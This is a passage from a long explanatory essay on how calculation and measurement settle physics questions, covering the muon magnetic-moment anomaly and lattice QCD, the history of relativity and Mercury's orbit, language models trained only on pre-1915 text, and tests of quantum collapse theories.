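The other way is lattice QCD. QCD, short for quantum chromodynamics, is the Standard Model's theory of the strong force. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, and a computer generates thousands of random configurations of the quark and gluon fields, each with the probability that the theory assigns to it. To make these ordinary probabilities, the calculation treats time as an imaginary number, a standard mathematical device. For each configuration the computer works out how the electric current carried by quarks at one moment is correlated with the current a time t later. The average correlation, C(t), goes into a second formula:

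a(hadronic) = α² ∫ K(t) C(t) dt

where K(t) is another known function. No collision data appear in it.

The calculation replaces decades of collision-rate measurements with a few measured numbers, which it needs because QCD does not determine the quark masses or the physical size of the grid spacing. Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues (2026), in *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment*, set these using the masses of three hadrons (the pion, the kaon and the D_s) and the pion decay constant, which governs how quickly a charged pion decays. They took a further correction, for electromagnetism and the unequal masses of the up and down quarks, from the Theory Initiative.

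The grid calculation introduces its own errors, because the grid has gaps and covers only a tiny box, and the random sample is finite. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration reduced these errors in three successive calculations. In 2017 the largest error came from the size of the box, which was 6 femtometres wide, only a few times the width of a proton. For the 2020 calculation, the team ran extra simulations in an 11-femtometre box and adopted better algorithms to reduce the random noise, improving the overall precision by a factor of 3.4. In 2024 they improved it by a further factor of 1.6, partly by using a finer grid.

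To remove the effect of the gaps between grid points, the team computes the answer at seven spacings, from 0.13 down to 0.048 femtometres, and extrapolates to zero spacing. Several curves fit the results about equally well, so the choice of curve is a small case of underdetermination inside the calculation. The team tries many curves, gives more weight to those that fit well with few adjustable constants, and includes the spread among their extrapolated values in the uncertainty.

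The computing effort was very large. The finest grid has 128 points along each direction in space and 192 in time, about 400 million in total, and the team generated around 5,000 field configurations on it. The 2024 calculation's main set of simulations contains more than 23,000 configurations across all grid spacings. Stokes and colleagues thank the operators of 13 supercomputers in Germany, France, Italy, Finland and Australia.

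### How the gap closed

In 2020 the Theory Initiative used collision data to predict a value of 116 591 810(43) × 10⁻¹¹ for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. Brookhaven's measurement was more than three standard deviations higher. When Fermilab confirmed that measurement in 2021, the gap grew to 4.2 standard deviations.

Until then, lattice calculations had uncertainties so wide that their results agreed with both the collision data and the muon measurement, which left the odds between theories nearly unchanged. BMW's 2020 calculation was the first with a precision close to that of the collision data, and it gave a markedly higher value. The table shows the leading part of the vacuum polarization, without the smaller corrections that bring the 2025 figure down to 7045.

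| Source of the value | Leading vacuum polarization |
|---|---|
| Theory Initiative 2020, from collision data | 6931 ± 40 |
| BMW 2020, lattice | 7075 ± 55 |
| BMW 2024, lattice with some collision data | about 7151 ± 32 |
| Theory Initiative 2025, lattice average | 7132 ± 61 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues 2026, lattice | 7149 ± 81 |
| Value that would match the muon measurement exactly | 7170 ± 15 |

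One new calculation was weak evidence against decades of experiments, and the Theory Initiative did not switch methods immediately. BMW did its 2024 calculation blind, multiplying its data by unknown random numbers and removing them only when the analysis was final. The Mainz and RBC/UKQCD collaborations also obtained high values. Alexandrou and colleagues added another blinded calculation in 2026. These groups put quarks on the grid in different ways, so it is less likely that one technical flaw misled all of them.

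The groups also compared the contribution from times corresponding to distances of 0.4 to 1.0 femtometres, where noise and the size of the box have little effect. The lattice results for this window agree closely with one another and lie above most of the values from collision data.

The data had meanwhile become harder to defend. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment, at a collider in Novosibirsk, reported a much higher rate of pion pairs than most earlier experiments. It had 34 million pairs, and its three methods of counting them agreed to within 0.2%. A panel of experts questioned the team in detail and found no mistake. CMD-3's rate implies a pion-pair contribution of 5260 ± 42, compared with 5060 ± 34 in the 2020 consensus. The increase of 200 is almost exactly the difference between the two Theory Initiative values in the table.

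Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the experiments now disagreed too much for a meaningful average, and that there were no scientific grounds for discarding any of them. They used the lattice average instead, which raised the total to 116 592 033(62), only 38(63) below the measured value.

So calculation did replace a large body of data, but a new experiment, CMD-3, helped. Without it, the Theory Initiative would have had to choose between a fairly coherent set of measurements and a few new calculations, and might have waited longer. BMW's most precise result also still uses collision data for distances beyond 2.8 femtometres, where the lattice calculation is noisiest, because the experiments agree with one another there. Those distances contribute about 5% of the value.

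The new prediction greatly weakened the case for new particles. With the 2020 prediction, the gap between theory and measurement would now be 262 ± 45. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that gap favours a theory whose new particles contribute exactly 262, by about 16 million to one over the Standard Model. With the 2025 prediction, the same muon measurement favours the Standard Model over that theory by about 450 to one. The 16 million figure was only as reliable as the error estimates on the collision data, which now look too small.

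The agreement does not rule out new particles in general. With an uncertainty of 63, an extra contribution of 160, about as much as the whole weak force contributes, would be only two standard deviations away. Jegerlehner estimates the effect of a new particle at roughly (α/π)(m/M)². By this formula, a gap of 262 would correspond to a particle about 100 times as heavy as a proton. The Large Hadron Collider would probably have found such a particle, though some versions of supersymmetry could produce the same gap with heavier ones. A particle ten times heavier still would contribute less than 3 units, too little to detect at the precision of either the prediction or the experiment.

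### Why the old data disagree

Nobody has yet explained why most of the collision data gave a lower value. The discrepancy also appears in the next, much smaller correction, which Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated as −101.6 ± 0.6 in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*. Their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from a value based on collision data from before CMD-3. It is not wholly independent evidence, since it builds on the Mainz group's earlier work on the main contribution.

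Jegerlehner thinks theory can account for most of the mismatch. In a collision, the photon can mix with the rho, a short-lived hadron that decays into two pions, and this distorts the measured rate. Lattice QCD leaves this mixing out, so Jegerlehner argues that physicists should also remove it from the collision data. Decays of the tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, provide some support, because they produce pion pairs without the mixing and predictions that use them come out closer to the lattice value. But the correction would apply to every electron-positron experiment, so it would also raise the higher results and can't explain why the experiments disagree with one another.

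At energies near the rho, CMD-3's results differ from those of KLOE, an experiment in Italy, by more than five standard deviations, according to a preliminary report by the BABAR collaboration, *New precise measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026).

The newest evidence comes from BABAR, a detector in California that stopped taking data in 2008. Its collaboration published a value for the pion pairs in 2009, using about half the data, and in November 2026 Lees and colleagues published a new analysis of all of it. The hard part is telling pions from muons. In 2009 the team identified the particles one by one from the signals they left in the detector. For the new analysis, it used the angles at which they came out. Pion pairs follow a sin²θ pattern, while muon pairs at higher energies follow 1 + cos²θ, so the overall distribution of angles shows how many of each there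 were. The method also let the team keep slower particles that the first analysis had excluded.

The team hid its results behind six secret scaling factors to avoid steering towards a preferred answer. It had looked at preliminary results in 2025 but hid them again before making the final improvements. As a check, it compared the number of muon pairs with the number predicted by electromagnetic theory. The ratio was 0.992, with an uncertainty of 0.007.

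BABAR's new value for the pion-pair contribution is 5259 ± 52, compared with 5133 ± 38 in 2009. Lees and colleagues find that, over the energies most experiments cover, the new result agrees with CMD-3 but differs from KLOE by 4.2 standard deviations and from BESIII, an experiment in Beijing, by 3.0. It is also consistent with the lattice calculations. This is good evidence that the higher rate is right, but the 2009 analysis still counts. Combining the two BABAR results gives 5178 ± 41, about a third of the way from the old value to the new one.

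BABAR has also found a possible source of error in the other experiments. Colliding particles often emit extra photons, and analysts rely on simulations to correct for them. The BABAR team measured these photons and found that Phokhara, a widely used simulation, predicted about 25% too many single extra photons close to the beam and omitted all events with two extra photons. Lees and colleagues say this raises questions about experiments such as KLOE, which relied heavily on the simulation. BABAR keeps events with extra photons, so the fault affects it much less. Someone will have to re-examine KLOE's analysis to find out how much the fault affected it.

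More lattice calculations would make the Standard Model's prediction more precise, but they can't show what went wrong in a detector. They also can't rule out that new physics affects the collisions themselves, a possibility Alexandrou and colleagues mention. Because a lattice calculation assumes the Standard Model is true and a collider records what actually happens, both values could be correct and still differ. Several experiments are now preparing new measurements and analyses of the pion pairs. MUonE, a proposed experiment at CERN, would measure the vacuum polarization from how muons scatter off electrons, without counting hadrons.

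## Relativity: what Einstein settled by reasoning and what needed measurement

Albert Einstein had to invent his theories before he could calculate anything from them, whereas the physicists who calculated the muon's magnetism used a theory that others had finished decades earlier. Special relativity, from 1905, deals with space, time and light, and general relativity, from 1915, adds gravity. Special relativity had a rival that made exactly the same predictions, so no experiment could have decided between the two. General relativity's rivals made different predictions from it. More than fifty years earlier, astronomers had published one of the measurements that distinguished between them.

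### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's postulates

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, which filled all of space. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so it should be moving through the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this motion by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombining them. They mounted the equipment on a stone slab floating in mercury, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*.

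If an arm has length L and the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v, the round trips should take

along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If light travels through an ether, a round trip along the arm parallel to the Earth's motion should take slightly longer than one along the perpendicular arm. Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, which should have shifted the pattern of light and dark bands by 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley found a shift of less than a twentieth of that.

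The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). That makes the two times equal. The Earth's diameter would shrink by about 6 centimetres. By 1905, with corrections from Henri Poincaré, Lorentz's theory related positions and times in the ether (x, t) to those in a moving laboratory (x′, t′) by

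x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²/c²)

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

In Lorentz's theory, t is the true time and t′ is the time shown by a clock disturbed by its motion through the ether. Einstein derived the same equations from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and they all measure the same speed of light. In his theory, neither t nor t′ is the true time, and the ether has no role.

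Physicists at the time often treated Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as one. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann reported that the paths of fast electrons contradicted this "Lorentz-Einstein" theory and fitted a rival theory by Max Abraham better. Lorentz was close to giving up. Einstein replied in 1907 that Abraham's theory was improbable, because its assumptions about the electron had no support from a wider range of phenomena. Alfred Bucherer's measurements of 1908 supported Lorentz and Einstein, as did later ones. Einstein had been right to give the theories' prior plausibility more weight than a published measurement. But neither Kaufmann's experiment nor Bucherer's could show whether there was an ether.

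Most physicists eventually chose Einstein's version for three main reasons. The first was that the ether's state of rest made no observable difference, much like the constant velocity that van Fraassen added to Newton's universe. This is a good reason to drop the ether, but a feature that makes no observable difference is not always redundant. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a program that searches a physical model for features it can remove without changing any prediction. In one simulated system it found five candidates, but only one was redundant. The other four were symmetries, each linked to a conserved quantity. When Einstein removed the ether, he kept the symmetry that physics works the same way at any constant velocity.

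The second reason was that Lorentz's theory relied on a coincidence. Lorentz had derived the shortening from the electrical forces that he thought held matter together, so the ether would be undetectable only if every other force behaved in the same way. Einstein's theory requires all forces to behave this way. Whether this counts as evidence for Einstein depends on what Lorentz's followers assumed. Physicists later discovered the strong and weak nuclear forces, and both behave as Einstein's theory requires. If a follower had given each new force an even chance of doing so, the two discoveries would favor Einstein by 4 to 1. But if the follower had assumed from the start that every force behaves this way, both theories would have made the same prediction, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

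The third reason was that Einstein's approach led to a successful theory of gravity and the ether did not. This made his approach a better guide for research, but an ether theorist can always adopt its results afterwards. Physicists therefore had only prior odds against the strictest form of Lorentz's theory. Lorentz accepted all of Einstein's equations and still believed in the ether when he died in 1928.

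### Mercury and the rivals to general relativity

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found another 38 arcseconds per century that were unexplained, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43. At that rate alone, the perihelion would take three million years to go once round the Sun.

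Le Verrier explained Mercury's unexplained motion by proposing a planet, Vulcan, whose mass and orbit he could choose to fit it. After astronomers failed to find Vulcan, others proposed a ring of dust near the Sun. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016, not 2. This also gives 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury. But it would have moved the closest point of the Moon's orbit by roughly 140 arcseconds a century, and better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out within ten years.

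After 1905 Newton's theory had a second problem, because in it gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity does not allow. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a consistent replacement that describes gravity with a single number at each point of space and time. In the same year Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a more complicated one, in which gravity changes the geometry of space and time. General relativity keeps that idea but has different equations.

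Physicists later found a compact way to compare such theories. Near the Sun, most of them differ mainly in two numbers: γ, which measures how much a mass curves space, and β, which measures how far the effects of gravity depart from simply adding up. In arcseconds,

Mercury's excess advance per century = 43 × (2 + 2γ − β) / 3

bending of starlight at the Sun's edge = 1.75 × (1 + γ) / 2

| Theory | γ | β | Mercury's excess advance | Bending of starlight |
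|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton with Vulcan or dust | – | – | 43, by adjustment | 0.87, if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström, 1913 | −1 | 1/2 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 0 | 3/4 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 1.75 |

Reasoning alone did not eliminate Nordström's theory of gravity. It was consistent, simpler than Einstein's, and made all bodies fall at the same rate, as experiments required. But it predicts that Mercury's perihelion shifts in the opposite direction to the shift astronomers observe.

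Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the figure of 18 arcseconds in 1913. Einstein didn't publish it, and he kept the theory for two more years. Keeping it was reasonable, because dust might have accounted for the other 25 arcseconds. He gave the theory up in the autumn of 1915, when he found that it also failed for rotating systems and that his argument for its equations was faulty.

On 18 November 1915 Einstein presented a new calculation. In general relativity, the advance per orbit is

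6πGM / [c² a (1 − e²)]

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43. Nothing in the formula could be adjusted to fit.

Einstein gave the astronomers' value as 45 ± 5. If the 5 is a standard error, the measurement favors general relativity over the 1913 theory by about two million to one. It favors general relativity over Newton's theory with dust by only about 7 to 1, assuming the dust could equally well have produced any advance from 0 to 100. Newton's theory with dust of the right mass would have fit the measurement just as well as general relativity.

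Le Verrier's anomaly had therefore been on record for 56 years before it favored general relativity over any other theory. Until then, it counted against Newton's theory combined with the assumption that neither dust nor Vulcan was pulling on Mercury. A better reasoner could have shortened the wait, though perhaps not by much. Special relativity rested on decades of experiments with light and electricity, so work on general relativity could not plausibly have started much before 1905. In his notebook from 1912 and 1913, Einstein wrote down equations very close to the final ones but rejected them, partly because he misunderstood how they reduce to Newton's. Someone who had avoided that mistake could have reached the result for Mercury about three years sooner, with no new data.

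### What the 1919 eclipse added

Newton's theory, with dust added near the Sun, and general relativity can both account for Mercury's orbit, but general relativity predicts that the Sun bends starlight twice as much. Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. Arthur Eddington went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and a second team went to Sobral in Brazil.

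At Príncipe, cloud left only two usable plates, which gave a bending of 1.61 ± 0.30 arcseconds. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 ± 0.12. Astronomers at the time quoted the "probable error", a range with an even chance of containing the true value, so the standard errors are about 1.5 times as large. With those standard errors, the Príncipe result favors Einstein's 1.75 over the Newtonian 0.87 by only about 4 to 1, while the result from the Sobral telescope favors it by about 100 million to 1.

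A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value. Its images were blurred, and the astronomers gave the result little weight because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. Critics have called this decision convenient. In 1979, staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the plates with a modern machine and obtained 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds. The plates had contained better information than anyone could extract in 1919, and the new measurement supported the decision to give the original result little weight.

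The eclipse measurements thus made the repairs to Newtonian gravity very improbable, which no calculation about Mercury could have done. Einstein also could not have built his theory to fit the bending of light, because nobody had measured it before.

### Whether Einstein already knew

Einstein reportedly said that if the eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence in a 2007 essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that wrongly passes one hypothesis in a million provides about 20 bits and would leave around 100 candidates. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had most of the evidence needed to believe general relativity when he singled it out for serious attention,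 and probably had more than enough, because people use evidence inefficiently.

Einstein knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had checked to about one part in twenty million. He also knew that any new theory had to agree with special relativity and, for weak gravity, with Newton. These requirements ruled out many possible equations before he calculated anything about Mercury's orbit.

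But the argument starts from a theory that turned out well. If 100 theorists each have 20 bits of evidence and each picks one of the 100 remaining candidates at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is right. Historians will remember that person, who will seem to have had 27 bits of evidence. Only a few people worked on relativistic gravity before 1915, so this kind of luck cannot explain much of Einstein's success. His other theories are a more serious problem for the argument.

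In March 1914 Einstein wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted his system, whether or not observations of that year's eclipse succeeded. The system, which he had published with Grossmann, predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.87 arcseconds. The observations would have contradicted this prediction, but the First World War and bad weather prevented them. In 1925 he announced that he had found the true way to unify gravity and electromagnetism, but he soon abandoned it. He worked on another unified theory from 1928 until about 1931, and on others until his death in 1955. None succeeded. He was about as confident when he was wrong as when he was right, so an outsider could learn little from his confidence about whether a theory was correct.

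Einstein had less data to work with in his failed attempts to unify gravity and electromagnetism than he had for general relativity. Hardly any unexplained measurement pointed towards such a union, and he mostly ignored the nuclear and quantum physics that others were discovering. Yudkowsky's counting argument applies to these theories too, since many candidates remain when there are few bits of evidence, however attractive one of them looks.

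The evidence available in 1919 did not rule out every possible alternative to general relativity. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory that adds a second field to Einstein's and contains an adjustable constant, ω. In their theory, β = 1 and γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω). With ω = 50, Mercury's excess advance is 42.4 arcseconds per century and the bending of starlight at the Sun's edge is 1.73 arcseconds, both well within the measurement errors of Einstein's day. In 2003 physicists used radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft to show that ω must exceed about 40,000 if the theory is correct. Larger values remain possible, and as ω grows the theory's predictions get arbitrarily close to Einstein's, much as Proca's approach Maxwell's when the photon mass shrinks.

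### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses this kind of history to argue against believing our best theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating every rival they could think of, but missed one that fitted the same evidence and that later scientists accepted. Scientists probably still miss such theories. The argument is most damaging to reasoning by elimination, which finds the true theory only if scientists have thought of it. An astronomer in 1860 who listed an unseen planet, dust and a slightly different power law for gravity would have eliminated all three and still had no correct explanation of Mercury's orbit.

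Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* reviews the main replies to Stanford from scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true. Some critics say that Stanford chose convenient episodes from history. P. D. Magnus argues that scientists use elimination less often than Stanford's argument requires. Others, such as Anjan Chakravartty, restrict belief to the parts of a theory most closely tied to its success. This last reply suits gravity fairly well, since Newton's inverse-square law survives in general relativity as a very good approximation, while his instantaneous force does not. But sorting a theory's parts this way is much easier after its replacement has arrived. In 1860, the instantaneous force would have seemed at least as secure as the law's exact exponent of two.

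Spelda and Stritecky propose a different solution. They think people overlook alternatives partly because of the habits of human thought, and that machine learning, which works differently, could search where people do not. They suggest adversarial learning, in which typically one neural network generates artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. The generated examples would show scientists what else is possible given the evidence, and theorists could then check whether their theory allows for those possibilities.

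Spelda and Stritecky do not claim that this would help with exactly equivalent theories, such as Lorentz's and Einstein's, or with Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. A person would still have to turn the generated phenomena into a theory, and could do so in several ways. Finding the theory was the hard step in explaining Mercury's orbit, and the network that Harvard and MIT researchers trained on simulated orbits did not produce one.

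### Language models that stop before relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a direct test of whether a machine could invent such a theory. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff is needed because the training data of modern models already includes the theory.

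Several groups have since trained models on old text alone. The closest attempt at Hassabis's test is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who used text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without following the physics.

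Hla made the task easier than the one Einstein faced. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained one version by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. Picking out those few observations from everything in print in 1900 was a large part of the original achievement. Later knowledge may also have got in by accident, since the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla trained the pre-1900 version separately on filtered text to avoid that.

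Leakage of this kind is hard to prevent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931 that can still give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in through wrong dates in library catalogues and modern introductions to old books, among other ways. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their text. Modern models usually write the answers used in the later, conversational stage of training, which introduces modern ideas, so the team built those answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

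The same difficulty affects an experiment on the Copernican revolution. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a very small model, with 110 million parameters, on general English books after filtering out passages about modern astronomy. He then trained it further on works from before Copernicus, such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*, and asked it to complete 1,680 sentences. Another AI model judged that 3.3% of the completions clearly stated that the Earth moves. One of these said that the Earth turns on its axis, but the statement appeared in a muddled passage about Saturn and Jupiter.

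This is weak evidence of invention. The rate was higher, 4.2%, before the model was trained on any of the old astronomy, which suggests that the moving Earth came from the general books. Many of those were written after Copernicus, and De Bernardis acknowledges that the filters could not catch every indirect reference. Ancient authors also knew the idea, since Ptolemy discusses whether the Earth rotates and rejects it. About 94% of the completions were only partly coherent, so the model could not have derived what a moving Earth implies.

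The larger historical models are also weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Size of training text | Score on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% |
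| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | 51.6% |

The model did no better than guessing on school science questions. Some of them would have puzzled anyone in 1900, but a model this weak was unlikely to discover quantum theory. We can therefore infer little from its failure about what a strong reasoner could do with the same texts. Poor transcription of the old texts is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

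These models can go slightly beyond what they have read. After seeing a few examples of computer programs, talkie sometimes wrote a correct one-line program, although its training text predates digital computers. In one case it received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question but do not report a test of it.

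Asking a historical model for an essay may also underestimate what it has learned. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Historical models did best when scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer, but commercial models were far better at writing answers freely. One could test physics the same way, by comparing the probabilities that a model trained on text from before 1915 assigns to Einstein's equations and to Nordström's.

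Some researchers doubt that bigger models of this type would pass. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too few data to find general relativity by spotting patterns, and could not have deduced its starting assumptions from anything else. In Zahavy's view, Einstein needed abduction, a third kind of reasoning in which one proposes a new explanation. Zahavy thinks a language model could prove the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with them.

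Mathematics has since provided some evidence against such a firm limit. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, because the system had introduced small new abstractions and had not simply searched through cases. Mullainathan added that it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Einstein did much of this too, using geometry that Grossmann showed him.

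Hassabis's test would supply many of the same ingredients. Texts published by the end of 1911 include Einstein's 1907 argument that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, Hermann Minkowski's union of space and time, and Einstein's first prediction that the Sun bends starlight. They also include Newcomb's figure for Mercury, so the machine could check its theory against a measurement. But most of the physics and much of the mathematics appeared in German, and Luo and Levine's models were trained almost entirely on English text.

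## Interpretations of quantum mechanics and Bell's theorem

Most physicists gave up Lorentz's ether easily, because Einstein's theory worked just as well without it. Quantum mechanics also has rival versions that make the same predictions, but physicists still disagree about them after a century. In 2025 *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% favored the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohm's theory and about 4% theories of spontaneous collapse. 24% thought their favorite was correct, and the rest considered it only adequate or useful.

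The dispute is about what happens in a measurement. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, ψ, which can spread over many places at once and changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The Born rule says that the probability of finding the particle at a given place is |ψ|², the squared size of the wavefunction there. Suppose an electron's spin is in a combination of up and down, with amplitudes α and β, and an instrument with a pointer measures it. If the Schrödinger equation also governs the instrument, then

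(α|up⟩ + β|down⟩) |ready⟩ → α|up⟩|pointer left⟩ + β|down⟩|pointer right⟩

where each bracket |…⟩ names a state. The result contains both pointer positions, but anyone who looks sees only one. Textbooks add a rule that a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single outcome, without defining which interactions count as measurements. This is the measurement problem.

### Many worlds, guided particles and real collapses

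In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping the Schrödinger equation and dropping the collapse. Both pointer positions are then real, and an observer who looks at the pointer becomes two observers who see different results. The two observers can't notice each other because the two pointer positions affect vast numbers of air molecules and photons differently, which stops the branches from interfering. Physicists call this process decoherence.

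David Bohm's theory of 1952, which revived an idea of Louis de Broglie's, adds particles that always have definite positions. The wavefunction guides them. A single particle of mass m moves with velocity

v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the slope of the wavefunction and Im takes the imaginary part. The wavefunction still contains both pointer positions, but the pointer's particles are in only one of them. Results look random because nobody knows exactly where the particles started. If their positions follow the distribution |ψ|² at one time, the equation guarantees that they always will, so the theory reproduces the Born rule for positions. It needs no separate rule for energy or spin, because experimenters read every result from the position of something, such as a pointer or ink on paper.

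Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. In the best-known one, which GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) published in 1986, each particle's wavefunction occasionally shrinks spontaneously to a region about 10⁻⁷ metres across. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) gives the rate as about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, so a lone electron would collapse on average once every 300 million years or so. In a pointer with 10²³ particles, one of them collapses within about a ten-millionth of a second. Since the particles' positions are linked, that collapse puts the whole pointer in one place. A later version, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), replaces the sudden collapses with a continuous random process.

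Everett's and Bohm's theories agree on the probability of every measurement outcome, as *Strong Determinism* (2022) explains, provided that Everett's followers can make sense of probability when every outcome happens. Bohm's followers also have to assume that particle positions were initially distributed according to |ψ|². On these assumptions, no experiment can distinguish the two theories, at least for slow particles that are never created or destroyed. Collapse theories make slightly different predictions, so experiments can test them.

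### Experimental limits on collapse

Random jostling would make charged particles emit faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays with a dark matter detector that holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon under a mountain in Italy. In data equivalent to watching 1.16 tonnes of xenon for a year, they found no significant excess over the known background.

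The amount of radiation in CSL depends on λ/r², where λ is the collapse rate and r is the distance over which a collapse acts. The team found that this ratio must be below 3.7 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre, with 95% confidence. GRW's original values give 10⁻², nearly three times the limit, and the experiment was the first to exclude them. The team assumed that the jostling is equally strong at all frequencies, so versions in which it is weaker at high frequencies could survive.

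A lower collapse rate would also fit the data, but the rate can't be reduced indefinitely as Proca's photon mass can. A collapse theory has to make visible objects collapse, or it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Theorists often set the minimum rate by requiring that a barely visible disk of graphene, 10 micrometres in radius, collapse within about 10 milliseconds, roughly the shortest time the human eye can resolve. Experiments could therefore lower the upper limit until it reaches the minimum, though the minimum depends on a judgment about what has to collapse and how fast.

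Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose separately proposed that gravity causes collapse. In their proposal, an object in two places at once stays that way for a time of about

τ = ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that depends on how much the two arrangements of mass differ. For point particles E would be infinite, so the theory has to spread each particle's mass over some distance R₀. One natural choice, following Penrose, is the distance over which an atomic nucleus is already spread by its own motion, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in cold germanium.

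*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 test of the theory with its length parameter, R₀, set to about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. Diósi's equations predicted 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ detections, with R₀ in metres, or about 144,000 for that value. The germanium detector recorded 576, of which known sources accounted for about 506. XENONnT has since shown that R₀ must exceed 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. If R₀ were above roughly 10⁻⁷ metres, a person could see an object about 10 micrometres in size in two places before it collapsed. The values between these two limits span a factor of about 200.

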